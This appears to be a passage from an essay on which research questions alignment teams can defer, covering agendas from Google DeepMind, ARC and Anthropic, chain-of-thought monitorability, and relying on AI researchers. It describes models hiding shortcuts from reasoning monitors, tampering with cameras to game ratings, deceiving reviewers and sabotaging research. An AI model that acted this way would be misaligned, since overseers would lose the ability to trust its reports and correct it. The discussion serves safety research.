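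The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier, and laboratory biologists had no special authority on either subject. But nobody at the meeting took responsibility for returning to them. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, despite having signed the treaty banning biological weapons. The scientists probably could not have prevented this. Most of them had no way of knowing about it, and their rules, which protected people against accidents, were unlikely to stop a government that meant to do harm.

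The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as evidence arrived. Specialists in infectious disease who met in 1977 judged that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. Government researchers then tested the original worry by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

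The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientists presented this evidence as more complete than it was. Participants at the 1977 meeting had agreed that one weakened strain would not cause an epidemic, but they had not settled the risks to laboratory workers or the risks from other organisms. Researchers and companies also wanted looser rules. But the mouse experiments were a real test, and a bad result would have been a strong reason to keep the restrictions.

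James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake because no disaster had followed. That does not show he was right, because there would also have been no disaster if the experiments had been dangerous but well contained. Given what people knew in 1974, the pause was reasonable because it was short, easy to reverse, and gave researchers time to do experiments that could justify ending it.

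### Choosing cases by their outcomes

People remember Challenger because it exploded. They rarely write books about worrying components that never failed, although hundreds of other shuttle parts had the same classification as the booster joints. An investigator can start from the accident and trace the warnings back, but a manager in 1985 had to pick out the right warning from many others.

Suppose that 1% of projects end in disaster, and that engineers write an alarmed memo before 90% of disasters but also during half of the projects that end well. Learning of a memo then raises the probability of disaster only from 1% to 1.8%. Someone who studied only disasters would find memos almost every time and conclude that they were excellent predictors.

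The Earth's survival in 1945 does not show that the calculation about igniting the atmosphere was sound, because nobody would have been left to record a mistake. The calculation has to be judged from the physics and later measurements. American weapons designers made a serious error in the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, largely because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A history that included the 1946 report but left out this test would make physicists' safety calculations look more reliable than they were.

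A single case can refute a general claim. CAST disproved the belief that suppressing a sign of danger must reduce the danger, and Challenger showed that a problem can be present on many successful flights and then destroy the vehicle. But neither shows how often such cases occur, which a team needs to know to decide how many of its own questions it can safely defer.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose cases before they know the outcomes. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad did something close to this in 2015 by examining every cancer drug use that the US regulator had approved from 2008 to 2012. It had approved 36 of them because of a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour. Several years later, studies had shown longer survival for 5 and no such gain for 18, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown. This is much better evidence than CAST of how often a substitute measure can be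 trusted, though only for cancer drugs.

The example team can collect similar evidence about itself from its register of deferred questions, as long as it reviews every entry, not only those that caused trouble. If 40 questions reach their review dates and the team finds that 3 had already affected a decision without anyone noticing, it has a first estimate of how often its deferrals go wrong.

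## What alignment agendas have assumed and postponed

Few alignment teams publish a list of deferred questions, but several have stated in published agendas what they assumed and what they left for later. Some of these agendas are old enough to compare with what happened next.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues listed five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's agenda. Each one lets them leave something out.

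| Assumption | What the researchers leave out because of it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI within the current paradigm, by applying more computing power and data to learning and search | Safety methods for AI built in some other way |
| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | Plans that rely only on human overseers |
| Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Slow research with stronger guarantees, such as formal methods, as the main approach |
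| AI may speed up its own development | Plans that give people years to react |
| Abilities will not jump far while inputs grow gradually | Protection against arbitrarily capable AI |

Some of these assumptions would be much more dangerous to get wrong than others. If AI stopped at the human level, preparing for more capable systems would have wasted effort but harmed nobody. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about progress stalling within the current paradigm, which would reduce both the danger and the need for their work. But if a new paradigm replaced the current one, the danger would remain and many of their plans would no longer fit. They think this is unlikely in the near future because no alternative has comparable results, expertise or funding.

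Most of the deferrals depend on the last assumption, that abilities grow without large jumps, because otherwise researchers could not see a deferred risk coming. However, Shah and colleagues measure continuity against inputs such as computing power, and don't assume how fast progress will be in calendar time. Suppose a warning sign appears three scale-ups before a risk becomes real. If each scale-up takes a year, researchers have three years to respond. If automated research shortens each scale-up to three months, they have nine months, which is only enough time for the example team to finish its test of carry-over.

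Shah and colleagues recognise this problem. Their deferrals are safe only if safety research speeds up too. They expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally at first, since both involve running experiments and building datasets. But some steps will speed up less than others. Even if AI could write the example team's test tasks in a day, the team would still have to recruit human judges.

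They gave three reasons for postponing goal drift:

- In 2020 Ajeya Cotra had predicted that AI would lag well behind people for a long time at learning how to learn.
- François Chollet and colleagues had built a benchmark of this skill, ARC-AGI, to be easy for people and hard for AI.
- Current architectures process text in parallel during training, which limits how many steps of reasoning a model can do one after another.

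The benchmark was already weak evidence, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 76% on the original version in December 2024. The architectural limit is a better reason, though models can partly get around it by writing out their steps. Shah and colleagues said which ability to watch for but not what score should reopen the question, so people can disagree about whether that ability has already appeared.

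They postponed the novel risks of superintelligence for another reason. Nobody can yet list the abilities a superintelligent system would have, so researchers don't know what to protect against. They also expect AI systems to have taken over much of the research by then, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best to align its successor. This deferral therefore depends on training that produces aligned models.

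### Designing for the worst case

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, tried to avoid having to answer many empirical questions. In *My research methodology* (2021), he observed that most ways of preventing deception depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they change with scale. He looked instead for training methods that would work whatever those facts turned out to be. He aimed to prevent "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction.

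Christiano alternates between proposing a training method and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he thinks the story is unlikely to come true.

One method Christiano considered trains a system to make plans, with people rating each plan by watching a predicted video of its results. He imagined that the system might understand the world better than the raters do and find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks wonderful regardless of what is happening. Christiano did not know whether or when this would occur, but it was consistent with everything he knew, so he moved on from the method.

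Christiano next considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. That could fail if the system's understanding of the world were too complex to divide into pieces the assistants could check. A third method searches only for models of the world that people can understand. His first story of how this method could fail involved a computer simulating in detail a world that included the computer itself. He rejected that story because such a simulation is impossible, but a less extreme version still seemed plausible to him.

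A team with a method that passed this test would not need to know whether good behaviour naturally carries over to tasks that can't be checked, because the method would have to work either way. Thinking of a way a method could fail is also often faster than running an experiment. However, there may be no method that passes. Christiano put the chance of finding one that looked sound at 25–50%, and hoped that a failed search would at least reveal simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable.

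Some empirical questions remain even then. A safe method might require 1% more resources than an unsafe one or a hundred times as many, and only experiments could show which. When every method seems doomed, Christiano also allows himself to add an assumption about the world and discard the failure stories that violate it. He thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights, so he wanted experimental work to continue alongside it.

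Critics objected that Christiano's stories about how a method could fail involve networks unlike any real one, such as a network that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms. He replied that a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complex reasoning too. That is a fair reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show that the failure is likely enough to justify years of work.

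UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists a narrower version of the approach among its open questions, which is to work out how bad the worst case could be under stated limits. For a medical system, researchers would make some assumption about an attacker's power and calculate the greatest harm the system's errors could cause, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. A developer could then accept average-case evidence where the worst error is a typo and require more than that where it is an overdose.

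ARC's current plan grew out of this work but depends on a large empirical question. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against the bad behaviour they predict. Christiano, who announced in *Returning to ARC* in August 2026 that he was rejoining as executive director, describes two bets. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was.

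So far ARC has reported fairly general methods for estimating the averages of certain random products about as well as sampling does. Explaining a large trained model is far harder. But Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Finding out that early would greatly reduce the time and effort spent on trying the plan.

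David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical. He argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" only because people write those words together. If ARC accepts facts like this without explanation, it might also accept "the model always behaves nicely" and could then miss a deceptive model.

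ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation may take simple facts about the training data as given but must derive everything else from how the network works. For example, an explanation of a chess-playing model should let researchers estimate how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than they could by playing out many games. ARC has postponed most of the work on separating facts about the data from facts about the network until it knows whether it can explain networks in purely computational settings. This order makes sense because the separation is useless if the explanations can't be found. But another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the postponed problem, so success at the first stage would not yet make any model safer.

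Christiano's reasons for starting now conflict with Google DeepMind's reasons for waiting. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that protections are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability will arise. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods will break down, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of the AI without it taking over. He expects that people could then delay the AI's development for months or years, while focusing mostly on immediate threats. If a new method takes three years to develop and the delay lasts one, researchers must start at least two years before the breakdown.

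He also doubts that watching the methods fail would teach researchers much. In his view, a model that hacks a website to get reward and one that would seize a government differ mainly in capability. This is the main disagreement between the two positions. If he is right, waiting uses up time and yields little information. If early failures are informative, as they often are in engineering, some of ARC's current work will turn out to have addressed the wrong problem.

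Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of a takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are consistent if, for example, ARC's work adds five percentage points to the chance of success and success would cut the risk by 40%. In a reply to a commenter, he gave one of the main arguments against his choice, which is that existing methods can probably be made to work, but developers may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover, and more people working on those methods could help developers apply them better.

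### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be and a use for the company's research in each. Anthropic did not commit to any one of them.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What the research would be for |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Training useful systems and showing that they are safe |
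| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Finding safe training methods and spreading them |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Gathering evidence of this and raising the alarm |

This let Anthropic start work before settling how hard the problem was. It could develop a technique and then try to break it. Developers could use a technique that held up, and if every technique failed, the failures would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic put most weight on the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research could make the most difference.

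Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in the portfolio. A pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so years of good results might be consistent with either. The company chose to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. This is a sensible default, but Anthropic didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

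Anthropic did not hedge on one central claim, that safety research needs access to the most capable models. It argued that some problems appear only in large models and that methods such as debate work only on them. Christiano's pen-and-paper work needs no such access. Anthropic admitted that building these models could speed up a dangerous technology, so if safety research did not need them, the company would lose a major reason for existing.

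Anthropic's "low" risk rating of August 2026 is consistent with an intermediate scenario, but by the company's own 2023 reasoning, it can't rule out a pessimistic one.

### Whether sparse autoencoders help

In the harder of the intermediate scenarios, Anthropic thought its best hope might be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a network has learned. For several years, researchers in this field put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept people can recognise.

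Researchers could measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder's features reproduced the network's original activity, and they could look at examples to see whether a feature seemed meaningful. Neither check shows whether the method is useful in practice. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on the network's activity. The probes did better and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

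The comparison with probes matters more than the autoencoders' own score, because there is little reason to use a tool that catches 90% of harmful prompts if a simpler and cheaper one catches 95%. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Kantamneni and colleagues also say that the autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

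*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason for the poor results. The researchers created artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Accurate reconstruction was a poor proxy for finding the true features, just as suppressing extra heartbeats in the 1980s was a poor proxy for keeping patients alive.

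Researchers could not test whether sparse autoencoders help until someone had built good ones, so it was reasonable to defer the question at first. But linear probes were already familiar, and comparing the two methods earlier might have saved a lot of work. The Google DeepMind team did act on the answer once it had one, which not every team would do after working on a method for years.

### Whether a model's reasoning stays readable

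Overseers can also learn about a model by reading what it writes before it answers. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues treated this as one of several design choices that might make oversight easier. Three months later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called it a new but fragile opportunity.

Their case rests partly on the architectural limit that Google DeepMind cited when it postponed the question of goal drift. If a model can't do many steps of reasoning internally, it has to write some of them down to solve a hard problem, so a complicated plan for sabotage should leave traces in the text. This makes the example team's second question easier to answer, because the written reasoning only has to include the steps that a dangerous plan needs, not everything that leads to an answer.

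The joint paper called the opportunity fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. Training might make the text drift from ordinary language, new architectures might reason without words, or a penalty on bad thoughts might teach a model to stop writing them down. The researchers asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider this when training and releasing models.

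Shah and colleagues had also advised caution about using a monitor as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning is dangerous because the model may keep taking them without mentioning them. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90. After its developers penalise it for each mention, it still takes 100 but mentions only 30. Anyone reading its reasoning would see two-thirds fewer shortcuts, while the number of hidden ones would have risen from 10 to 70.

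Many deferred questions become easier to answer as tools improve, but any of the changes the joint paper warned about would make this one harder. A company that waits a year may have a model whose reasoning reveals little, and may already have built safeguards that depend on people reading that reasoning. The example team should study this question early. If it can't, it can keep copies of today's models and avoid penalizing written reasoning during training, so that it can still answer the question later.

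### How many people work on superintelligence

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett complained in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they listed were ARC, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. They wrote that most other safety researchers did indirect work such as testing capabilities, assessing risks, containing misaligned models and advising on policy. They later softened the title and said they were not calling this division of labour a mistake.

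One long reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, because it included research on supervising models, interpreting them and understanding how they generalise. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities. We can't tell from these figures whether the field has grown, because the writers may not have counted the same kinds of work.

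Part of the dispute is about words. One commenter distinguished methods that would work at any level of ability from methods for the first superintelligent systems. The second kind might be much easier to find, and could be enough if those systems then helped to align their successors. Another commenter pointed out that Nguyen and Barnett had counted some work on debate, although debate doesn't work at every level of ability either. Jha and colleagues recommend more specific terms than "alignment" for cases like this, since people who use the word may be worried about different dangers.

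Even if the two sides agreed on terms, they would disagree about whether lessons from current models will help with much more capable ones. The long reply accepted that existing methods might break down and that people undervalue foundational work, but called it "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. Other commenters thought that work on today's models favours methods that succeed only because the models are weak.

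Commenters also argued about whether theory can get far without experiments. One cited general relativity as evidence that it can, and another thought engineers could have built atomic bombs with very few experiments if they had spent 10 to 100 times as much. A critic replied that the bomb's designers needed measured reaction rates that no theory could supply. Someone else objected that experiments on a real superintelligence could kill everyone, so researchers have to rely on theory, however poor its record.

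Counting researchers can show whether anyone is working on a question that other teams have deferred, though it can't settle any of this. Kitcher argues that a field may need some people on a less promising method even when every team has good reasons to choose the more promising one. Christiano's 20–30% is only a guess, but even a much lower figure would justify having some researchers prepare for existing methods to fail.

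## Leaving questions to AI researchers

Google DeepMind's researchers postpone work on the novel risks of superintelligence partly because they expect AI systems to be doing much of the research by then. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, February 2026) applies this reasoning more generally and recommends putting off most questions that nobody needs to answer before AI can do far more of the work. The post is about AI strategy, meaning research on how people should handle the arrival of very powerful AI, which includes a good deal of alignment.

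### The case for waiting

The argument has five premises:

1. There are more open questions than researchers have time for.
2. At some point AI, along with growing human attention, will greatly increase the capacity to answer them.
3. Research done today could then turn out to be worth far less, unless somebody uses it before that point or it improves the AI help.
4. Many decisions about extremely advanced AI can wait until then, when people will also see the problems more clearly.
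5. AI progress is continuous enough that small changes tend to come before the corresponding large ones.

Vaintrob and her co-authors conclude that human researchers should work mainly on questions whose answers people will need before AI researchers can help, even if other questions matter more in the end.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. For the second, the post imagines a time when capacity for strategy research is 100 times today's. The writers guess that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives one reason to expect growth on this scale. It estimated that global research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

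The argument depends most on whether AI help arrives before the decisions that need it. Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in what order AI abilities will arrive. If AI systems learn to design stronger AI systems two years before they become good at strategy, people will have to make many important decisions without much AI help.

Someone who follows the argument might also never start, because however good AI researchers become, better ones will be on the way. Vaintrob and colleagues accept this objection, but recommend a low-effort first attempt even at postponed questions, partly in case researchers have misjudged which ones can wait.

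They think researchers should assume that a question about the later stages of AI development can wait unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

| Subject | Questions to postpone | Questions to work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning superintelligent AI | How to align a superintelligence that appears in a world much like today's | How misaligned AI could do harm before superintelligence, and how to build systems safe enough to trust with harder work |
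| Deals with misaligned AI | Exactly which goals would lead an AI agent to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people's work | Whether agents capable of making deals will exist before people want to make them |
| Welfare of AI systems | How companies should respond to different kinds of statements that models make about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

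They also would not defer some very abstract work, such as finding better concepts for thinking about alignment. AI may be able to do research within existing concepts before it can come up with good new ones, and some foundational questions may take many years of work that people can't do in parallel. They accept that working directly on superintelligence now is reasonable on some views of the future, such as Christiano's. He thinks a new alignment method could take longer to develop than people can delay the AI that needs it.

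The example team should work on its first three questions itself, because it has to choose a training method by December 2027. Help from AI researchers would come in time only if it arrived near the fast end of the 1.5-to-15-year range. The fourth question, whether long reasoning could change a model's goals, is a better one to defer as long as the company keeps its eight-hour limit on tasks.

The argument for deferring is also stronger for strategy questions than for experimental ones. Strategy research is mostly thinking, which AI could speed up a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, so a team gains less by postponing questions that require them.

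### How far to discount a question

In a comment on the post, Toby Ord, who wrote the 2014 paper on the timing of research, agreed that timing matters but objected that nobody can be certain which questions AI will take over. In his example, there is a 50% chance that people and AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, in time to be useful, and a 50% chance that they will do hardly any more. Work done today would keep less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second.

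If q is the probability of the later work, then today's work keeps roughly this fraction of its value:

(1 − q) + q × 0.01

With q at 50%, the fraction is about a half, and at 90% it is about a tenth. Research projects often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so the best project on a question with a 50% chance of later work may still be worth more than the best project on a question that can't wait. Ord therefore weighs timing alongside other factors rather than using it to rule questions out.

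He applied the same reasoning to a whole portfolio of research. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value. The value of the next month of work is then inversely proportional to the number of months already spent. As under Peirce's rule, researchers do best when the next month is worth the same on every question. For equally important questions, the time x to spend on question i is therefore

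xᵢ ∝ 1 − qᵢ

Suppose a team has 16 months to divide among three equally important questions, and the chances that later work will make its efforts redundant are 0%, 50% and 90%. It should spend 10 months on the first question, 5 on the second and 1 on the third. Another month on any of them would then be worth 0.1 (1/10, 0.5/5 and 0.1/1, respectively). If the team spent all 16 months on the first question, another month on it would be worth only about 0.06.

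Ord thought this called for more work on later-stage questions than the small first attempts the post recommends. But his result depends on logarithmic returns, which make the first month on any question very valuable. The test of carry-over takes the example team nine months, and one month of it would produce no answer. A small team may therefore have to study a question properly or drop it, while a field with hundreds of researchers can come closer to Ord's proportions.

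Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the post, accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned the framing. He suggested that someone working on a late-stage question should plan for the futures in which AI help fails to arrive, and ask how much they could change those futures. He expected those futures to go worse than the others, but did not know whether people today have more influence over them or less. If today's work would do three times as much good in those futures as Ord's calculation assumes, a question with a 90% chance of later help should keep about 30% of its value instead of about 10%. Cotton-Barratt added that people may be able to make AI help more likely to arrive in time, and Ord agreed that this could be important.

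Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about how confident anyone can be that the help will come. Ord had said it is hard to reach or exceed 90%. Cotton-Barratt thought higher figures were sometimes reasonable, because a very rapid advance in AI would bring enormous progress in many fields. Similarly, he said, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone went to the Moon. The difference matters because at 99%, today's work keeps only about 2% of its value.

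Ord answered that the help might not come, for several reasons. People outside AI companies might not have access to the best tools. They might need the answer sooner than expected, because new ideas take time to spread. AI might become very good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy and other conceptual work. Ord's caution seems right for alignment, where the conceptual questions are among the hardest and a decision about a new model may come up as soon as engineers can build it.

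### Where waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse asked in 2025 when people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence. They can't, for one, when the problem arrives before superintelligence does. For example, a company that uses AI agents to do its research has to decide how far to trust them long before any superintelligence exists.

Waiting also fails if the chance to solve a problem disappears in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways this can happen. An early decision can set a precedent that is hard to overturn. An agreement to share power may be possible only before powerful AI exists, while people do not yet know who will control it. Similarly, in alignment, a change in training could make models' written reasoning unreadable before anyone has studied it.

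Time lags can also make people miss the chance to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. They point out that technological progress would speed up without speeding up people's thinking or the schedules of their institutions. In 2020 an American regulator's advisory committee met to consider a COVID vaccine almost a month after the manufacturer announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

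For the same reason, AI help shortens only part of a project's lead time. Even if AI could write the test tasks and analyse the results instantly, the example team would still need six of its ten months to test carry-over and act on the answer.

Finally, people can't put off questions about what AI help will be like until that help arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide these questions into when the help arrives, how good it is and who can use it. They recommend building AI tools that improve collective decision-making now, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI. In alignment research, the quality of the help depends largely on whether anyone can rely on its results.

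### Asking AI whether to trust AI

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, an essay that grew out of the same discussions as the post, says that a wise group would understand, among other things, which questions people can safely leave to AI systems and which they need to reason through themselves. The writer worries about people leaving either too many questions to AI systems or too few.

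People can't leave the question of whether AI research is trustworthy entirely to AI. Suppose a team asks an AI system to investigate it, and the system reports that the research is trustworthy. A reliable system would report this if it were true, but a system that had learned to produce whatever its reviewers approve of might report it too. If both kinds of system are equally likely to give a favourable report, the report is no evidence about which kind the team has.

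The example team has this problem because asking about carry-over also means asking whether to believe its own model's research. The model can write test tasks and run the experiments, because people can check those steps. But the team needs some evidence about the model that does not depend on the model's judgement.

This also affects Ord's calculation. Later work makes today's work redundant only if the AI help arrives and people have good grounds to rely on it. If the team puts the chance that the help arrives at 90%, and the chance that people then have good grounds to rely on it at 50%, its work has a 45% chance of becoming redundant. The work therefore keeps about 55% of its value, rather than 10%. Even that may be too low, because a wrong answer that people believe can do more harm than no answer.

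Some plans try to avoid this circularity by going in small steps. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first confirm that a fairly weak AI agent is not scheming. That agent then helps to assess a slightly stronger one, which helps to assess the next, and so on up to superintelligence. If each gap is small, each agent may be good enough for its part of the work. But the errors can add up. If every assessment has an independent 3% chance of wrongly approving an agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 26%. A wrongly approved agent could also make later mistakes more likely, since it would help to assess its successors.

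### Errors without sabotage

Such a plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in the second case people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could still fail if honest research contains mistakes that nobody notices. A company would then deploy a dangerous system while believing it to be safe.

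Tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success. On a fuzzy task, such as judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on that judgement teaches the agent the same mistakes. A team can therefore more safely leave a question to AI when the answer is a proof that a computer can check than when it is a judgement about what the evidence means.

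Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent's mistakes may be harder to find than a human researcher's. One is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose reviewers would catch 80 of every 100 errors in an agent's research, and training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the 20 they would miss. Reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80 and may conclude that the research is ten times as reliable, although the same 20 errors still get past them.

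Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might infer from the name what researchers are looking for. Such mistakes could be harder to catch because reviewers will have to hurry to get through so much research. Eventually an argument may use concepts that people can't follow, and then they will have no way to check it.

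At present, people usually design the measures of alignment that agents then try to improve. If agents begin to design the measures too, a hidden flaw in one measure will spread to all later research that relies on it.

Combining the results is a separate problem, even when each one is correct. Research by copies of one model may share its blind spots, as the models of group selection shared their assumptions. For n equally accurate judgements, each pair of which has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

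n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten human experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent experts. A thousand copies of an AI model with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only about three, and adding more copies hardly helps. These correlations are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also assumes a simple pattern of correlation. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and that the pattern can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

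A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, so that people have less to combine. The company would then rely on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, which is also hard for people to check.

The paper is better at explaining how these failures could happen than at showing how common they will be. Its examples from current models are mostly errors that people caught, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also do not measure whether AI research contains more hidden errors than comparable human research. A company with no human researchers to spare might reasonably prefer imperfect AI research to none, as long as it would not deploy a model based on that research alone.

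The paper proposes several ways to find out more. Researchers could give agents the records of a project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether the agents reach the conclusions that people later reached. One group could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another group, with AI help, tries to find them. Suppose the second group finds 30 of 40 planted errors, along with 15 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 20 in total and the group missed 5. If genuine errors are harder to find, as the paper predicts, the group missed more than 5.

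### What AI researchers can do so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much research their systems do. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
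| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In the same report, OpenAI said the success rate also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The rapid improvement supports the premise that AI will add a lot of research capacity, but the unevenness supports Ord's worry that help may come late for some questions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

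These figures measure whether an agent finished an assigned task, not whether the task was worth doing or whether people drew the right conclusion from the result. An earlier set of OpenAI's figures, from September, also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 45 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 44%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Uncertain outcomes are likely to be more common on the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

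OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But they also had more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. It put the share at about 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

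The 26% measures how Anthropic divides its work, not how successful that work is, since Claude can lead a task without doing it well. The ratings also have the circularity described above, because one Claude model judged the work of another. The two models may share mistakes about what counts as leading a task, which could make the figure too high or too low.

The same announcement suggests that people can check only a little of the agents' work. Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. It is meant to catch dangerous actions, so it may miss honest mistakes in experiments entirely.

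Both companies' figures could change if AI companies agreed to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated one. A slowdown would probably delay AI help with alignment, but it would also delay the systems that need aligning. Whether a team should wait for that help would then depend on which of the two the slowdown delayed more.

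Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators could test the 26% figure by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.
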